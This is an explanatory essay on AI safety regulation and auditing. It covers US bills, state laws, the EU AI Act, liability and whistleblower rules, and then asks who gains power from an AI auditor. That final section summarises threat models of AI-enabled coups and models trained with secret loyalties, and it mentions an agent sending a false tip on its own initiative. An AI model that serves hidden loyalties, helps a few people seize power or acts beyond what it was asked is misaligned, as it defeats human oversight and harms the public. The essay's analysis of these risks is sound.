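President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it.

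Several bills in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act would do this without also setting binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
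- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* discusses two other proposals. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify leaders in Congress.

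California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. It also bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage those risks. It does not require an outside audit. According to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California wants mandatory audits too, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

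New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours but does not require an outside audit. The state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and restrict its sale. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluations in many cases. These checks focus more on models than on how a company makes decisions. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, protects people who report inside the company or to the authorities. People who go public get protection only under certain conditions, such as when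 nobody acted on an earlier report.

Neither the state and EU laws nor the accord's published commitments address audits by AI. The federal bills have no known provision on such audits, although their text could still change. The whistleblower rules do not cover AI systems, because California's protect employees and the EU directive defines a reporting person as a "natural person" (a human being).

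Liability for a wrong finding is also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions that frontier AI auditing still needs. Until such rules exist, ordinary contract and negligence law would probably apply. The most likely defendant is the firm that signed the report, because an AI agent can't be sued and has no money. The firm might try to recover its losses from the model's developer, but the terms of use may prevent this.

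The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could cover a false tip that an agent sent on its own initiative. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a wrong conclusion in an audit the agent was told to do.

### Who gains power from an AI auditor?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power. Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse, resign or warn someone. If AI systems that obey a few executives replace most of a company's staff, this check could disappear. They also warn of secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to work for everyone.

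Nobody has observed a takeover like this, so the argument rests on what future AI systems might be able to do. But part of it applies much sooner. A company that replaces 50 engineers with agents also loses 50 people who might have objected to an unsafe release. An AI auditor could partly make up for that loss by reporting instructions that break the company's rules, provided it does not answer to the executives who gave them. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, companies across the industry have controls that even their chief executives can't get around.

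The opposite worry is that oversight itself concentrates power. Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for problems. These include security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. Anthropic has good reason to do this, since a single employee could steal a model or secretly alter its training. But the same logs could show who had complained about the chief executive or spoken to a journalist.

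Executives who controlled the auditor could use it to find and remove the people most likely to resist them, which would worsen the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. The EU's AI Act lists AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, so its rules for high-risk systems might apply to an auditor that reads staff messages.

Giving an outsider control of the auditor protects staff from their managers, but an outsider who has read all of a company's messages could threaten to publish the embarrassing ones. If the outsider could also delay a release, it could demand favours before letting it go ahead. A government with this access to every leading AI company would gain enormous leverage over the industry, and Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as executives.

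Both worries are reasons to divide control of the auditor. One body could approve the questions, another could run the searches, and a third could decide what to do about the findings. Each search should leave a record that the other two bodies can inspect, so that they would notice a manager looking for a whistleblower.

Limiting what the auditor reads would also help. Executives' approvals and instructions deserve the closest attention because executives hold the power, and checking them requires far less surveillance than reading every employee's messages. In the invented case where staff used a model too early, the auditor could start with the access log and the approval ticket, and open the engineer's messages only if those two records disagreed.
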